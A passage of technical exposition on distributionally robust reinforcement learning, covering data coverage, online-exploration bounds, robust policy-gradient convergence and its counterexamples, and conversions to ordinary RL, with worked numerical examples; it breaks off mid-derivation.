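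The comparison with RFQI is weak evidence about which approach to robustness is better. RFQI and FQI both did badly on Pendulum and HalfCheetah even without perturbations. Cui and colleagues suggest that the data caused this. Both implementations build on BCQ, which keeps the policy close to the actions in the dataset, and many of those actions were random. SAC, by contrast, does well on data with a broad range of actions. If they are right, the failure comes from the base algorithm, not from the TV uncertainty set or the learned thresholds. Pendulum also breaks one of RFQI's assumptions. Its rewards are negative, so unless they are shifted first, a state worth 0 is the best rather than the worst.

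The choice of radius also put RFQI at a disadvantage. For each task, Cui and colleagues tried several KL radii, kept the one that gave DR-SAC the best performance, and used the same number as RFQI's TV radius. On Cartpole that number was 0.75. A TV adversary with that radius can send the cart to the fail state with probability 0.75 at every step, so the pole stays up for little more than one step on average.

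The five tasks show that a KL-based actor-critic method can run on continuous control problems and keep more of its reward than SAC under many modest changes, though training takes two to three times as long. They are weaker evidence about robustness in general. Most of the changes affect one or two quantities at a time, whereas the larger benchmark suites also vary several together. The radius came from a search that rewarded robustness on these tasks, which an engineer could not repeat for an unknown robot. The experiments also do not test the guarantee. On the two MuJoCo tasks, the environments with altered joint damping lie outside every KL ball around the original, so the theory does not predict DR-SAC's good scores there.

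## Where the training data come from

Most of the bounds so far assume a generative model, but in practice the learner has a fixed dataset, as in RFQI and DR-SAC, or collects data from its own runs in a simulator. In robust learning, the source of the data can determine whether the problem is solvable at all, because states that matter under the worst-case kernel may never appear under the nominal one.

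### Coverage in a fixed dataset

Theorists describe the quality of a recording by a coverage coefficient, which compares how often a policy visits each state–action pair with how often that pair appears in the data. An ordinary learner needs the data to cover the pairs that the best policy visits in the environment that produced them. A robust learner also needs the pairs which that policy would visit if the adversary chose the kernel. In its simplest form the robust coefficient is

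$$C_{\text{rob}}=\max_{P\in\mathcal U}\;\max_{s,a}\;\frac{d_P(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

where $d_P(s,a)$ is the share of time that the best robust policy spends at the pair under kernel $P$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the pair's share of the dataset. Suppose the worst kernel puts a robot on its back 10% of the time, and one recorded transition in 10,000 starts there. The coefficient is then at least 1,000, and the number of samples in the bound grows in proportion to it.

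Data recorded from an expert can have the same problem. If the best robust policy collects the data in the nominal environment, the ordinary coefficient has its ideal value of 1. But if that policy never falls there, the data contain nothing about getting up, and the robust coefficient is infinite.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024, revised July 2026) compares what the theorems for total-variation (TV) uncertainty sets require of the data. In the table, $H$ is the horizon, $\sigma$ is the radius, and the rates omit constants and logarithms.

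| Data | Further condition | Rate for an error of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Generative model | None | $\min\{H,1/\sigma\}\,H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Fixed dataset | Covers the best robust policy under every kernel in the set | $C_{\text{rob}}H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Fixed dataset (RFQI) | Full coverage, and a fail state | $C_{\text{full}}H^4SA/(\sigma^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Learner's own runs | None | Impossible in general |
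| Learner's own runs | Some state has a robust value of zero | $\min\{H,1/\sigma\}\,H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ |

An engineer cannot calculate $C_{\text{rob}}$ from a recording, because it depends on the true kernel and on the policy the learner is trying to find. The usual remedy is to record more varied behaviour, as Cui and colleagues did with random actions. Random actions reach more states near the policy's usual path, but they do not show what happens on a floor more slippery than the simulated one.

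### A state the agent never visits

A learner that collects its own data can choose where to explore, but Lu and colleagues use a two-state example to prove that this is not enough.

The reward is 1 per step in the good state and 0 in the bad state. Each episode lasts three steps and starts in the good state. Under the nominal kernel, the agent stays there whatever action it takes. In the bad state, one action leads back to the good state with probability $p$ and the other with a smaller probability $q$, but the learner does not know which is which.

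Take $p=0.9$, $q=0.5$ and a TV radius of 0.1. The adversary can now push the agent from the good state into the bad one with probability 0.1 at each step, and it can lower the two chances of escape to 0.8 and 0.4. A policy that knows the better escape action has a worst-case value of

$$1+0.9\times1.9+0.1\times0.8=2.79.$$

With the other action the last term is $0.1\times0.4$ and the value is 2.75.

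During training the agent collects a reward of 3 in every episode and never sees the bad state, so it can only guess which action is better. Theorists of online learning measure performance by regret, which here means the gap between the best worst-case value and that of the policy in use, summed over all episodes. In at least one of the two possible versions of the problem, a guessing learner loses 0.02 per episode on average, or 20,000 after a million episodes. Lu and colleagues join such problems into longer ones to prove that, for any algorithm, regret over $K$ episodes can be at least of order $\sigma HK$, in which case the learner is not improving as it sees more episodes.

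With a generative model the same problem is easy, because the learner can ask about the bad state directly.

The difficulty can remain even when the bad state is reachable. If the agent enters it with probability $2^{-H}$, every state is reachable under the nominal kernel, but the learner still needs exponentially many episodes to learn anything. Lu and colleagues also report an error in the proof of a 2022 result by Dong and others, which claimed regret proportional to $\sqrt K$ for TV sets whenever nominal transitions can reach all states.

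### When the worst state is worth nothing

Lu and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the lowest optimal robust value across all states is zero, which they call the vanishing minimal value condition. RFQI's fail state is a special case of this condition.

If the worst state is worth nothing, a TV adversary that moves probability there is in effect throwing it away. Lu and colleagues show that the worst-case mean then equals

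$$(1-\sigma)\,\min_{p\in\mathcal B}\mathbb{E}_p[V],$$

where $\mathcal B$ contains the distributions that make no next state more than $1/(1-\sigma)$ times as likely as it is under the nominal kernel. Every distribution in $\mathcal B$ uses only next states that training can produce. In the earlier two-outcome example, the worst member of $\mathcal B$ for $\sigma=0.1$ has a mean of 8.89. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 8, as before.

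The factor in front also solves the problem of states that are rare in training but not absent. Over $h$ steps, the adversary can make a path at most $(1-\sigma)^{-h}$ times as likely as it is in training, but rewards at the end of the path count only $(1-\sigma)^h$ as much. The two factors cancel, so a mistake in a state lowers the total reward by no more than expected from the state's frequency in training.

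Their algorithm, OPROVI-TV, estimates the nominal kernel from visit counts and runs robust value iteration on it. It adds a bonus to pairs that it has seldom tried, which draws the agent towards them, and follows the resulting policy for one episode before updating the counts. It finds a policy with error $\varepsilon$ within about

$$\min\{H,1/\sigma\}\,\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, for $\varepsilon$ up to a constant times $\min\{1,1/(\sigma H)\}$. This has the same form as the best possible rate with a generative model, although each episode supplies $H$ transitions. The extra factor of $H$ is normal in this setting, where the kernel may differ from one step of the episode to the next.

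The condition is less reassuring than the rate because it stops unvisited states from adding to regret without giving the learner any information about them. If the designer adds a fail state to the two-state example, the adversary will send the agent there instead of to the bad state. The choice of escape action then no longer affects the worst-case value, and regret stops growing. But the agent still does not know how to escape from the bad state, and a real robot that slipped into it would be no better off.

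In Lu and colleagues' inventory application, the condition holds because of how the designer chose to treat large backlogs. A shop has stock between $-B$ and $I$, where a negative number means unfilled orders, and can order up to $Q$ units per period. If the backlog exceeds $B$, the model stops tracking the shop and gives it zero reward for all remaining periods. The bound for learning an ordering policy is the one above, with $(B+I)Q$ in place of $SA$.

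The result also extends to sets that limit the probability ratio directly, without requiring a worthless state. The proof then requires a discount factor no larger than $1-\sigma$ to produce the same cancellation. The adversary can therefore make a next state at most $1/\gamma$ times as likely, the same limit as in the early proofs for fitted values.

### ORVIT and the missing assumption

KL and chi-squared balls never add new next states, so the exact two-state example cannot arise for them. Ghosh, Atia and Wang, in *ORVIT*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, study online learning with these sets and say that they need no additional assumptions beyond a smallest positive transition probability $p$ in the KL case. Their algorithm resembles OPROVI-TV, with bonuses suited to each divergence. For chi-squared sets they give a rate of

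$$\frac{H^5(1+\sigma)SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

transitions, and a lower bound of the same form.

A longer version of the rare-state example shows that this cannot be true of every problem with a fixed hidden constant. In each state of a 60-state corridor, a fair coin decides whether the agent moves on or leaves for a safe room, which pays 1 at the end of the episode. The corridor ends in two doors, one to the safe room and one to an empty room that pays nothing, and the learner does not know which is which. A chi-squared adversary of radius 1 can make every coin send the agent onwards, so the worst-case value depends entirely on the choice of door. In training, the agent reaches the doors only about once in $2^{60}$ episodes, or roughly $10^{18}$, but the formula gives about $2\times10^{13}$ transitions for an error of 0.1.

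The rate can therefore hold for all problems only if its hidden constant can grow exponentially with the horizon. In earlier work, He et al. (2025) avoid this conflict by assuming that the worst kernel visits no state vastly more often than the nominal kernel does. In the corridor, the ratio of visit frequencies is $2^{60}$. Ghosh et al. call the assumption impractical. They also list a lower bound from He et al. that grows with this ratio, but they do not reconcile it with their own result.

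A KL adversary of radius $\log 2\approx0.69$ has the same power over a fair coin. This example doesn't contradict the KL bound because the bound contains the factor $e^{2H^2}$, which is about $10^{1390}$ for episodes of $H=40$ steps. The matching lower bound has no such factor. Its dependence on $p$ is also unclear, since the paper's theorem has $1-p$ where its comparison table has $p$.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the algorithm on a gambling problem with 20 states and on a 4-by-4 version of FrozenLake, with episodes of 40 and 80 steps and radii of 0.05 for chi-squared and 0.1 for KL. Over 2,000 episodes, averaged across ten runs, it had lower robust regret than a standard non-robust algorithm and the method of He and others, and it needed fewer episodes to reach a given accuracy. Both problems have few states, and chance moves the agent among them, so neither tests what happens when an important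 state is very hard to reach.

### Exploring with fitted values

Visit counts are of little use in continuous tasks. A learner that uses a neural network or another general function class can instead keep every candidate value function that fits the robust Bellman equation well on the data so far, and act on the most optimistic one. If that function is too optimistic, the next run should reveal an error and rule out some candidates. The robust Bellman–Eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence of policies in which each can still reveal an error that the earlier ones missed. It replaces the number of states and actions in the bounds.

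Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, carry this approach over to several agents with different goals. As in RFQI, a second fitted function supplies the dual variables, and the function class must satisfy robust completeness. A coefficient $d$ measures how far the predicted worst-case values can be wrong when the Bellman errors on nominal data are small. The regret over $K$ episodes is then about

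$$d\sqrt K+Hd+HB^2\sqrt{K\log\left(|\mathcal F||\mathcal G||\Pi|\right)},$$

plus an approximation error for the dual variables. Here $B$ bounds the size of the dual loss, $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal G$ are the two function classes, and $\Pi$ is the set of deterministic joint policies.

The number of states does not appear explicitly in this expression, but its terms can depend on it. If the policies are unrestricted, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to the number of states. The coefficient $d$ can also be very large. In the corridor, a value function that is wrong only at the doors has a mean squared Bellman error of $2^{-60}$ on nominal data, yet it can overstate the worst-case value by 1. That makes $d$ exponential in the corridor's length, although Ghosh and colleagues put it at about the number of state–action pairs for tabular problems. For TV sets, their bounds include the square of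 an explicit coverage coefficient, so they again depend on the assumption about data.

The algorithm is also far from practical at scale. In each episode it fits values for every deterministic joint policy, then uses a separate procedure to find an equilibrium among them. A game with two agents, two actions each, ten states and five steps already has $2^{100}$ such policies, or about $10^{30}$. In experiments with a total variation (TV) uncertainty set, the method withstood changes in the transitions much better than its non-robust counterpart and was competitive with an exact tabular method, which can run only on small games.

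### RH-UCRL

In *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), three years before the two-state impossibility result, Curi, Bogunovic and Krause tried to combine guarantees, exploration and deep networks in one algorithm, RH-UCRL. The algorithm learns a model of how the next state depends on the current state, the agent's action and an adversary's action. For each input, the model outputs a prediction and an uncertainty estimate, which shrinks as data accumulate.

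The uncertainty leaves a range of possible dynamics. An optimistic estimate of a policy's return uses the most favourable dynamics in that range, and a pessimistic estimate uses the least favourable. In each episode the algorithm does the following:

1. It chooses the agent's policy with the best optimistic return against an adversary.
2. It chooses the adversary's policy that gives the lowest pessimistic return against that agent.
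3. It runs both on the real system and adds the data to the model.

At the end it returns the agent's policy with the highest pessimistic estimate.

The third step avoids the problem of unvisited states because the adversary leads the agent into difficult states during training. But it requires a system on which someone can carry out the adversary's actions. In Curi and colleagues' example of a car learning to brake, engineers would have to change the road surface between or during trials.

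The regret after $T$ episodes is at most of order

$$L_r\,C^H\beta_T^H H^{3/2}\sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T},$$

where $\Gamma_T$ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn, $\beta_T$ scales the uncertainty range, and $L_r$ limits how quickly the reward changes. The constant $C$ depends on how fast small differences in state can grow. Even if they do not grow at all from one step to the next, $C$ is at least 2. For a MuJoCo episode of 1,000 steps, $C^H$ is then at least $10^{301}$. For Gaussian processes, a statistical model with well-understood uncertainty estimates, the average regret does go to zero eventually, but the bound is meaningless at any number of episodes that anyone could run. The proof also takes for granted an exact solution of each max-min problem and a model whose uncertainty estimates are reliable. The experiments used ensembles of neural networks and approximate policy optimisation.

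Curi and colleagues compared RH-UCRL with other methods on six MuJoCo robots under three kinds of disturbance: outside forces, interference with the agent's own actions, and changes in mass. To measure worst-case performance under forces, they froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it for 200 episodes. RH-UCRL had the best worst-case returns overall in this test, and on the inverted pendulum it was the only method that kept the pole up. It was also mostly ahead when the agent's actions were interfered with, but simplified versions without the full exploration scheme came closer. When the mass changed, its returns stayed nearly constant on every robot except Walker.

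These are good results for 200 training episodes, and they concern exploration as much as robustness. The deep methods RARL and RAP had 1,000 episodes, or at most a million steps, whereas Zouitine and colleagues trained their robust methods for five million steps. The comparison shows that RH-UCRL learns from much less data, but not which method is more robust after full training.

The later online algorithms OPROVI-TV and ORVIT also maintain optimistic and pessimistic values, but they use the pessimistic ones only to set the exploration bonus. Their adversary exists only in the calculation, and the learner acts only in the nominal environment. The impossibility result depends on that restriction. Most of the sharp bounds in this later theory are again for tabular problems.

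### What a simulator allows

The restriction makes sense when the training environment is a factory or a hospital that nobody may disturb. It suits a physics simulator poorly, because an engineer using MuJoCo can change a robot's mass before each episode, make the floor slippery, or start the robot lying on its back. Domain randomization depends on such changes. Curi and colleagues also describe EPOpt, which depends on them too and gives more weight to the parameter settings where the policy does badly.

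In the two-state example, such an engineer could raise the chance of slipping to 0.1. About 400 episodes would then give 40 visits to the bad state, enough to try each escape action 20 times and distinguish a success rate of 0.9 from one of 0.5 with high confidence. A learner restricted to the nominal kernel could not make this distinction with any number of episodes.

Most online theory does not let the learner choose which transition kernel to sample from. A generative model lets the learner start from any state, but it still draws every next state from the nominal kernel. The mixture model of Li, Hu and colleagues is an exception, because each kernel in the mixture can be a separate simulator. Methods that train across the whole uncertainty set use far more informative data than most of the theorems allow, so those theorems do not cover them.

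## What policy-gradient guarantees do and do not cover

Deep reinforcement learning mostly improves a policy by gradient steps. The algorithm estimates how a small change in each parameter would affect the return, then moves the parameters slightly in the direction that increases the return most. Robust versions take the same steps against a worst-case kernel. A proof that these steps reach the best robust policy would be closer to engineering practice than a theorem about value iteration.

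### The gradient of a worst case

Most of this literature minimises a cost between 0 and 1 per step instead of maximising a reward, which changes only the signs. Let $J_P(\pi)$ be the expected total discounted cost of policy $\pi$ under kernel $P$, from a starting state drawn from a distribution $\mu$. The policy is a table with one probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ for each state–action pair. For a fixed kernel, changing one entry has the effect

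$$\frac{\partial J_P}{\partial\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d_P(s)\,Q_P(s,a),$$

where $d_P(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in $s$, and $Q_P(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking action $a$ there and following $\pi$ afterwards.

The robust cost is $J(\pi)=\max_{P\in\mathcal U}J_P(\pi)$. If a single kernel is the worst for the current policy, the gradient of $J$ is the ordinary gradient under that kernel. A small policy change may shift the worst kernel slightly, but this has no first-order effect on $J$ because the kernel already maximizes the cost. If several kernels tie for the worst, $J$ has a kink, and every weighted average of their gradients is a subgradient, which is used in place of the gradient. Projected subgradient descent takes a small step against a subgradient and then replaces each state's action probabilities with the nearest valid distribution.

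Since $J$ is not convex, the method could stop at a policy that no small change improves but a large change would. Ordinary tabular MDPs rule this out through a property called gradient dominance. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy,

$$J_P(\pi)-J_P(\pi^*)\le\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\min_s\mu(s)}\;\max_{\pi'}\sum_{s,a}\left(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi'(a\mid s)\right)\frac{\partial J_P}{\partial\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

The maximum on the right is the largest improvement that the gradient predicts for any change of policy. When it is zero, the policy is optimal. If a better policy existed, some state would have an action with a lower cost than the current mix, and shifting a little probability to that action would help as long as the agent visits the state. Every state therefore needs a positive starting probability. With 1,000 equally likely starting states and $\gamma=0.99$, the constant is 100,000, so the predicted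 improvement must fall to 0.00001 before the inequality guarantees an error of at most 1.

### The claim for general uncertainty sets

Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, claimed that a version of this property holds for robust MDPs with any compact uncertainty set, and nearly all sets in use are compact. In their algorithm, an inner loop searches for a kernel that is nearly the worst for the current policy, and an outer loop takes one gradient step on the policy under that kernel. According to their theorem, the number of policy updates needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the global optimum grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, even if the set is not rectangular.

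The claim did not contradict the known hardness of evaluating a policy's worst case, because the theorem assumes a sufficiently accurate inner loop. Experiments by Wang and colleagues also seemed to support the claim, but they could not test it beyond rectangular sets. They ran the algorithm on randomly generated rectangular problems of three sizes, with 50 instances for each setup, and its error against robust value iteration fell to zero.

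### The counterexample

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, refuted it with three states, two actions and two kernels. States $s_1$ and $s_2$ are free, and each visit to $s_+$ costs 1. The agent starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with probability 0.45 each and in $s_+$ with probability 0.1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. All transitions are deterministic:

| From | Action | Next state, kernel 1 | Next state, kernel 2 |
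|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | $a_1$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
| $s_1$ | $a_2$ | $s_+$ | $s_1$ |
| $s_2$ | $a_1$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
| $s_2$ | $a_2$ | $s_2$ | $s_+$ |
| $s_+$ | either | $s_2$ | $s_1$ |

A policy that always chooses $a_1$ never enters $s_+$ after the start, so its cost is 0.1 under both kernels. Under kernel 1, an agent that starts in $s_1$ and always chooses $a_2$ passes through $s_+$ once and then stays in $s_2$, where it incurs no cost. The policy that always chooses $a_2$ therefore has cost $0.1+0.9\times0.45=0.505$ under kernel 1 and, by symmetry, under kernel 2.

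Suppose this second policy begins to choose $a_1$ with a small probability $x$ in $s_1$ and $y$ in $s_2$. To first order, its cost changes by

$$-0.04x+7.33y\ \text{ under kernel 1},\qquad 7.33x-0.04y\ \text{ under kernel 2}.$$

Under kernel 1, choosing $a_1$ in $s_1$ only delays the visit to $s_+$, which slightly reduces the total cost. Choosing $a_1$ in $s_2$ moves the agent from a zero-cost state back to $s_1$, from which $a_2$ leads to $s_+$ again. This greatly increases the total cost because the agent spends most of its time in $s_2$. Under kernel 2, the roles of $s_1$ and $s_2$ are reversed.

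The worst-case change is the larger of the two expressions, which is at least their average, $3.64(x+y)$. Every small change therefore raises the worst-case cost, so the policy is a strict local minimum, with a cost five times the best achievable. Choosing each action with equal probability in both states gives a cost of about 1.94. If the probability of $a_1$ rises equally in both states, it has to reach about 95% before the cost drops below 0.505 again.

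Kitamura and colleagues also prove that subgradient descent started from this policy stays near it if the steps are small enough. With step size $\eta$, no action probability ever moves by more than $3\eta$. The proof covers only this starting policy, and others may do better. One such policy is still enough to disprove dominance, because the predicted improvement there is zero while the real gap is 0.405, and no constant can make the inequality true.

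The example depends on the link between the states. In the smallest sa-rectangular set containing both kernels, the adversary can send the agent to $s_+$ whenever the agent chooses $a_2$ in either state. Robust value iteration on that set would select $a_1$ everywhere, which is optimal, so the rectangular approximation that made the delivery robot too cautious does no harm here.

### The mistake in the proof

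Each kernel on its own satisfies gradient dominance, so each tied kernel offers some direction of improvement. But these directions can conflict, and then an average of the gradients may give no direction of improvement.

Wang and colleagues tried to get past this by bounding products of two vectors, the difference between two policies and a negated gradient. They replaced every entry of the policy difference with its largest entry. This gives an upper bound if the other vector has no negative entries, but the negated gradient has no positive entries because costs are never negative. For example, moving all the probability from one action to another gives a difference of $(1,-1)$. If the negated gradient is $(-2,-5)$, the product is 3, but the supposed upper bound is $(1,1)\cdot(-2,-5)=-7$. The resulting inequality requires a nonnegative number to be at most a nonpositive one, so it can hold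 only if the policy is already optimal.

Kitamura had made a similar claim with other co-authors in 2025. That proof assumed that averaging the tied gradients could not reduce the predicted improvement, which fails for gradients of $-1$ and $1$ because their average is 0. An erratum had already acknowledged the errors in both proofs, but only the counterexample showed that the theorem itself was false.

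Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, also claim global convergence at a rate of $1/\varepsilon^4$, and Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, claim it for mirror descent, a related method. Kitamura and colleagues list both among the papers that treat dominance as established where it fails or remains unproved. The counterexample does not directly contradict Li, Kuhn and Sutter, because they assume a convex set, which would also contain mixtures of the two kernels. But their guarantee for non-rectangular sets is in doubt until someone checks their use of dominance.

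### Why a better algorithm would not be enough

A cleverer method might escape from a bad local minimum. Kitamura and colleagues show that no efficient method can always do so, unless P = NP. For a finite set of kernels and known costs, they prove that it is NP-hard to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best for any

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma^3}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the threshold is about 48.5, on a scale where no cost exceeds 100. Earlier results showed that evaluating a policy or finding the exact optimum can be hard. Here, evaluating a policy is easy because an algorithm can compute its cost under each kernel in turn, but finding even a rough approximation to the best policy is still hard.

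The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false values to variables satisfies every clause in a formula. Each clause requires at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "$x_1$ is true" or "$x_4$ is false". In the robust MDP, every variable has a state in which the policy chooses true or false, and every clause has its own kernel. Under that kernel, the agent goes to a state for the clause, picks one of its three variables, and moves to that variable's state. If the policy's choice in that state satisfies the clause, the cost is zero from then on; otherwise it is 1 at every step. A satisfying assignment therefore gives a policy with zero cost under all the kernels. If no such assignment exists, every policy has a cost of at least the threshold under some kernel. The difficulty arises because all the clauses share the same variable states, much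 as one friction value affects many states of a robot.

The problem is still hard with a rectangular set of kernels if the costs are also uncertain and their uncertainty set is not rectangular. This case matters for robots that must keep several costs, such as energy use and collision risk, below fixed limits in the worst case. Even deciding whether any policy meets all the limits is NP-hard.

These worst-case results rule out a general theorem of the kind claimed in 2022, but they do not show that a task with three uncertain physical parameters is hard. The main construction needs as many kernels as the formula has clauses.

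### Conditions that restore the guarantee

Kitamura and colleagues prove that dominance holds, with the same constant as in an ordinary MDP, if every starting state has positive probability and either of two conditions holds for every policy:

- **A unique worst kernel.** Only one kernel attains the worst case, so there are no conflicting gradients. If only the costs are uncertain, this holds automatically.
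- **A robust action-value function.** Several kernels may tie, but one of them gives a cost at least as high as the others for every state and action. An action that improves on the policy under this kernel then improves on it under all of them.

The second condition covers sa-rectangular sets, which most of the sample-complexity theorems assume, and the r-rectangular sets of Goyal and Grand-Clement. For these, subgradient descent does reach the global optimum if it has exact subgradients, and the number of updates is at most of order

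$$\frac{A^4S^2}{(1-\gamma)^{18}\,(\min_s\mu(s))^4\,\varepsilon^4}.$$

In the running example, with all starting states equally likely, that is $10^{58}$ updates, compared with about 1,100 passes of robust value iteration. Nobody knows whether the rate is tight, but as it stands the theorem guarantees convergence without giving a useful estimate of how long it takes.

A designer can also make the worst kernel unique by penalising the adversary for its distance from the nominal kernel. The penalty $\frac{\tau}{2}\|P-P^0\|^2$ does this for any convex set, including non-rectangular ones, if $\tau$ is large enough. But a $\tau$ that large can leave the adversary little influence. With the smoothness bound of Wang and colleagues, the running example would need $\tau$ to be about $2\times10^{12}$, and the adversary could then raise the penalised cost by at most about 0.25 out of 100. A smaller penalty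 may work in practice, but the proof would not cover it.

Dynamic programming solves s-rectangular problems efficiently, but nobody has proved that subgradient descent always does. Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that it does, and they give a two-state s-rectangular example in which dominance holds even though both of their conditions fail.

### Worst kernels in closed form

Even where dominance holds, each policy update needs a worst kernel. Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, found a formula for it when the uncertainty set limits the size of the change in an ordinary vector norm. They return to rewards, so the adversary lowers the value $V$. For the Euclidean norm and a radius $\beta_{s,a}$, the worst kernel is

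$$P(s'\mid s,a)=P^0(s'\mid s,a)-\beta_{s,a}\,u(s'),\qquad u(s')=\frac{V(s')-\bar V}{\kappa},$$

where $\bar V$ is the average of $V$ over all states and $\kappa=\sqrt{\sum_{x}(V(x)-\bar V)^2}$. The vector $u$ is the same for every state–action pair, and only its multiplier changes. In matrix terms, the worst kernel is a rank-one change to the nominal one.

In the two-outcome example, $\bar V=5$, $\kappa\approx7.07$ and $u\approx(0.71,-0.71)$. A radius of $\beta=0.141$ moves 0.1 of the probability to the bad state and lowers the mean by $\beta\kappa=1$, from 9 to 8, as before.

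The worst kernel differs from the nominal one by a rank-one change, so the learner can use quantities for the nominal kernel to compute how often the policy visits each state under the worst one, without a separate optimisation. Up to logarithmic factors, computing one gradient then takes about $S^2A$ operations, the same as without an adversary. General convex optimisation takes about $S^4A$ for sa-rectangular sets and $S^4A^3$ for s-rectangular ones. In the running example, these counts are $10^7$, $10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, updates using this method were about 100 times faster than those of existing robust policy-gradient methods.

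The formula allows negative probabilities. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this can admit absurd models and make the policy too cautious. The problem is worst for nearly deterministic systems. If a transition leads to one next state with certainty, all other states have nominal probability zero, and the formula gives a negative probability to those with above-average values. The method also needs $\kappa$, which depends on the values of all states and has no obvious counterpart for a neural network. Kumar and colleagues rely on the earlier global guarantees for convergence. The new theorem supports their convergence claim for sa-rectangular sets, but the claim for s-rectangular sets now depends on the open problem.

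R-contamination sets, in which the adversary chooses the next state with probability $R$, are simpler still. Wang and colleagues prove that the best robust policy is the best ordinary policy with the discount factor lowered from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-R)$, so an engineer could find it with standard software.

### Wasserstein sets and continuous time

Two papers from 2026 extend policy gradients to settings closer to physical control. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) covers problems with a fixed number of steps and a separate Wasserstein ball for each state–action pair. It handles ties by computing a slope for each direction in which the policy could move. A single gradient vector exists only under further conditions, including that the adversary's transport problem has a unique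 solution.

For finite states and actions, the exact method improves the policy at every step, and any policy it converges to is stationary, though there is no proof that it is globally optimal. On small benchmarks, the learned policies came close to the exact solutions from dynamic programming. The experiments also tested an actor–critic version, which approximates the values and the policy with fitted functions, on one continuous-control problem.

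*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, 2026) replaces transition probabilities with differential equations that contain uncertain parameters. With exact gradients, the error of its double-loop method shrinks by a constant factor per iteration. With sampled gradients, the number of samples needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon$ for the final policy and $1/\varepsilon^2$ for the average over training.

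These rates are much better than $1/\varepsilon^4$, but they require gradient dominance separately for the policy and for the adversary, as well as convergence of the adversary's kernels. Given the counterexample, dominance is the assumption that most needs checking. In experiments on the linear–quadratic regulator, a textbook control problem with quadratic costs, with a neural network describing the dynamics, the continuous-time methods clearly beat discrete-time robust methods. This supports the new gradient formulas, but the test problem is far simpler than controlling a walking robot.

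### From exact gradients to training runs

The tabular theorems leave out much of what happens when engineers train a network against an adversary.

Exact subgradients require an exact worst kernel, and training finds only an approximate one. Wang and colleagues warn that errors in the inner loop can make the outer loop cycle, so they multiply the permitted error by $\gamma$ at each policy update. After 1,000 updates with $\gamma=0.99$, it must be about 23,000 times smaller than at the start. For rectangular convex sets, they bound the number of gradient steps the inner loop needs, but in the running example the bound is at least $3\times10^{23}$ steps for an error of 1.

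The inner search for the worst case is harder without rectangularity. Li, Kuhn and Sutter offer two methods whose guarantees do not depend on the disputed dominance claim. The first adds random noise to the adversary's gradient steps to escape local maxima. It finds the true worst case, but the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of uncertain parameters. The second is much faster, but its error bound depends on how far the uncertainty set is from being s-rectangular.

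A learner also has to estimate gradients from samples. The policy gradient contains $d_P(s)$, the share of time spent in each state under the worst kernel, but the training data are generated under the nominal kernel. Reweighting the recorded trajectories corrects for this in principle, but each trajectory's weight is the product of the probability ratios of its transitions. If the adversary makes each of 100 transitions 10% more likely, the trajectory's weight is about 14,000, and a few such trajectories can dominate the estimate.

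The theorems also assume that the action probabilities in each state can be changed separately, but the parameters of a network policy affect many states at once. A network can therefore reach a point where no small parameter change helps, even though changing the action probabilities in one state would. The constant in the dominance inequality also becomes infinite if some state has no chance of being the starting state, which is unavoidable with a continuum of states. Ordinary policy-gradient theory has both problems too.

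Finally, practical methods often update the policy and the adversary together instead of solving the inner problem first. This can fail even in a simple game. If one player chooses $x$ to minimise $xy$ while the other chooses $y$ to maximise it, the equilibrium is at zero, but simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1 spiral away from it, with the distance growing by about 0.5% per step. Smaller steps only slow the spiral. *A Single-Loop Robust Policy Gradient Method for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) presents a method that updates both sides in one loop, claims global convergence at a rate of $1/\varepsilon^4$, and reports faster and more stable convergence than a double-loop method. It leaves the analysis of noisy gradients and function approximation to future work, and adversarial training of neural networks involves both.

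## Turning the robust problem into ordinary reinforcement learning

Training a policy and an adversary together is often unstable. To avoid joint training, several groups keep a standard algorithm, such as SAC or value iteration, and change its reward, its training data or the environments it trains in. Engineers can then reuse well-tuned code. The theory behind these conversions is often clean, but some of it usually stops applying with neural networks.

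### Uncertain rewards as a penalty on the policy

The cleanest conversion applies when the transitions are known and only the rewards are uncertain. Suppose that in state $s$ the adversary can add any vector $u$ of Euclidean length at most $\alpha$ to the nominal rewards $r_0(s,\cdot)$, and has to choose it before seeing the action. This changes the expected reward by $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)u(a)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum cannot be lower than $-\alpha\|\pi_s\|$, where $\pi_s$ is the vector of action probabilities, and the choice $u=-\alpha\,\pi_s/\|\pi_s\|$ reaches this limit. Hence

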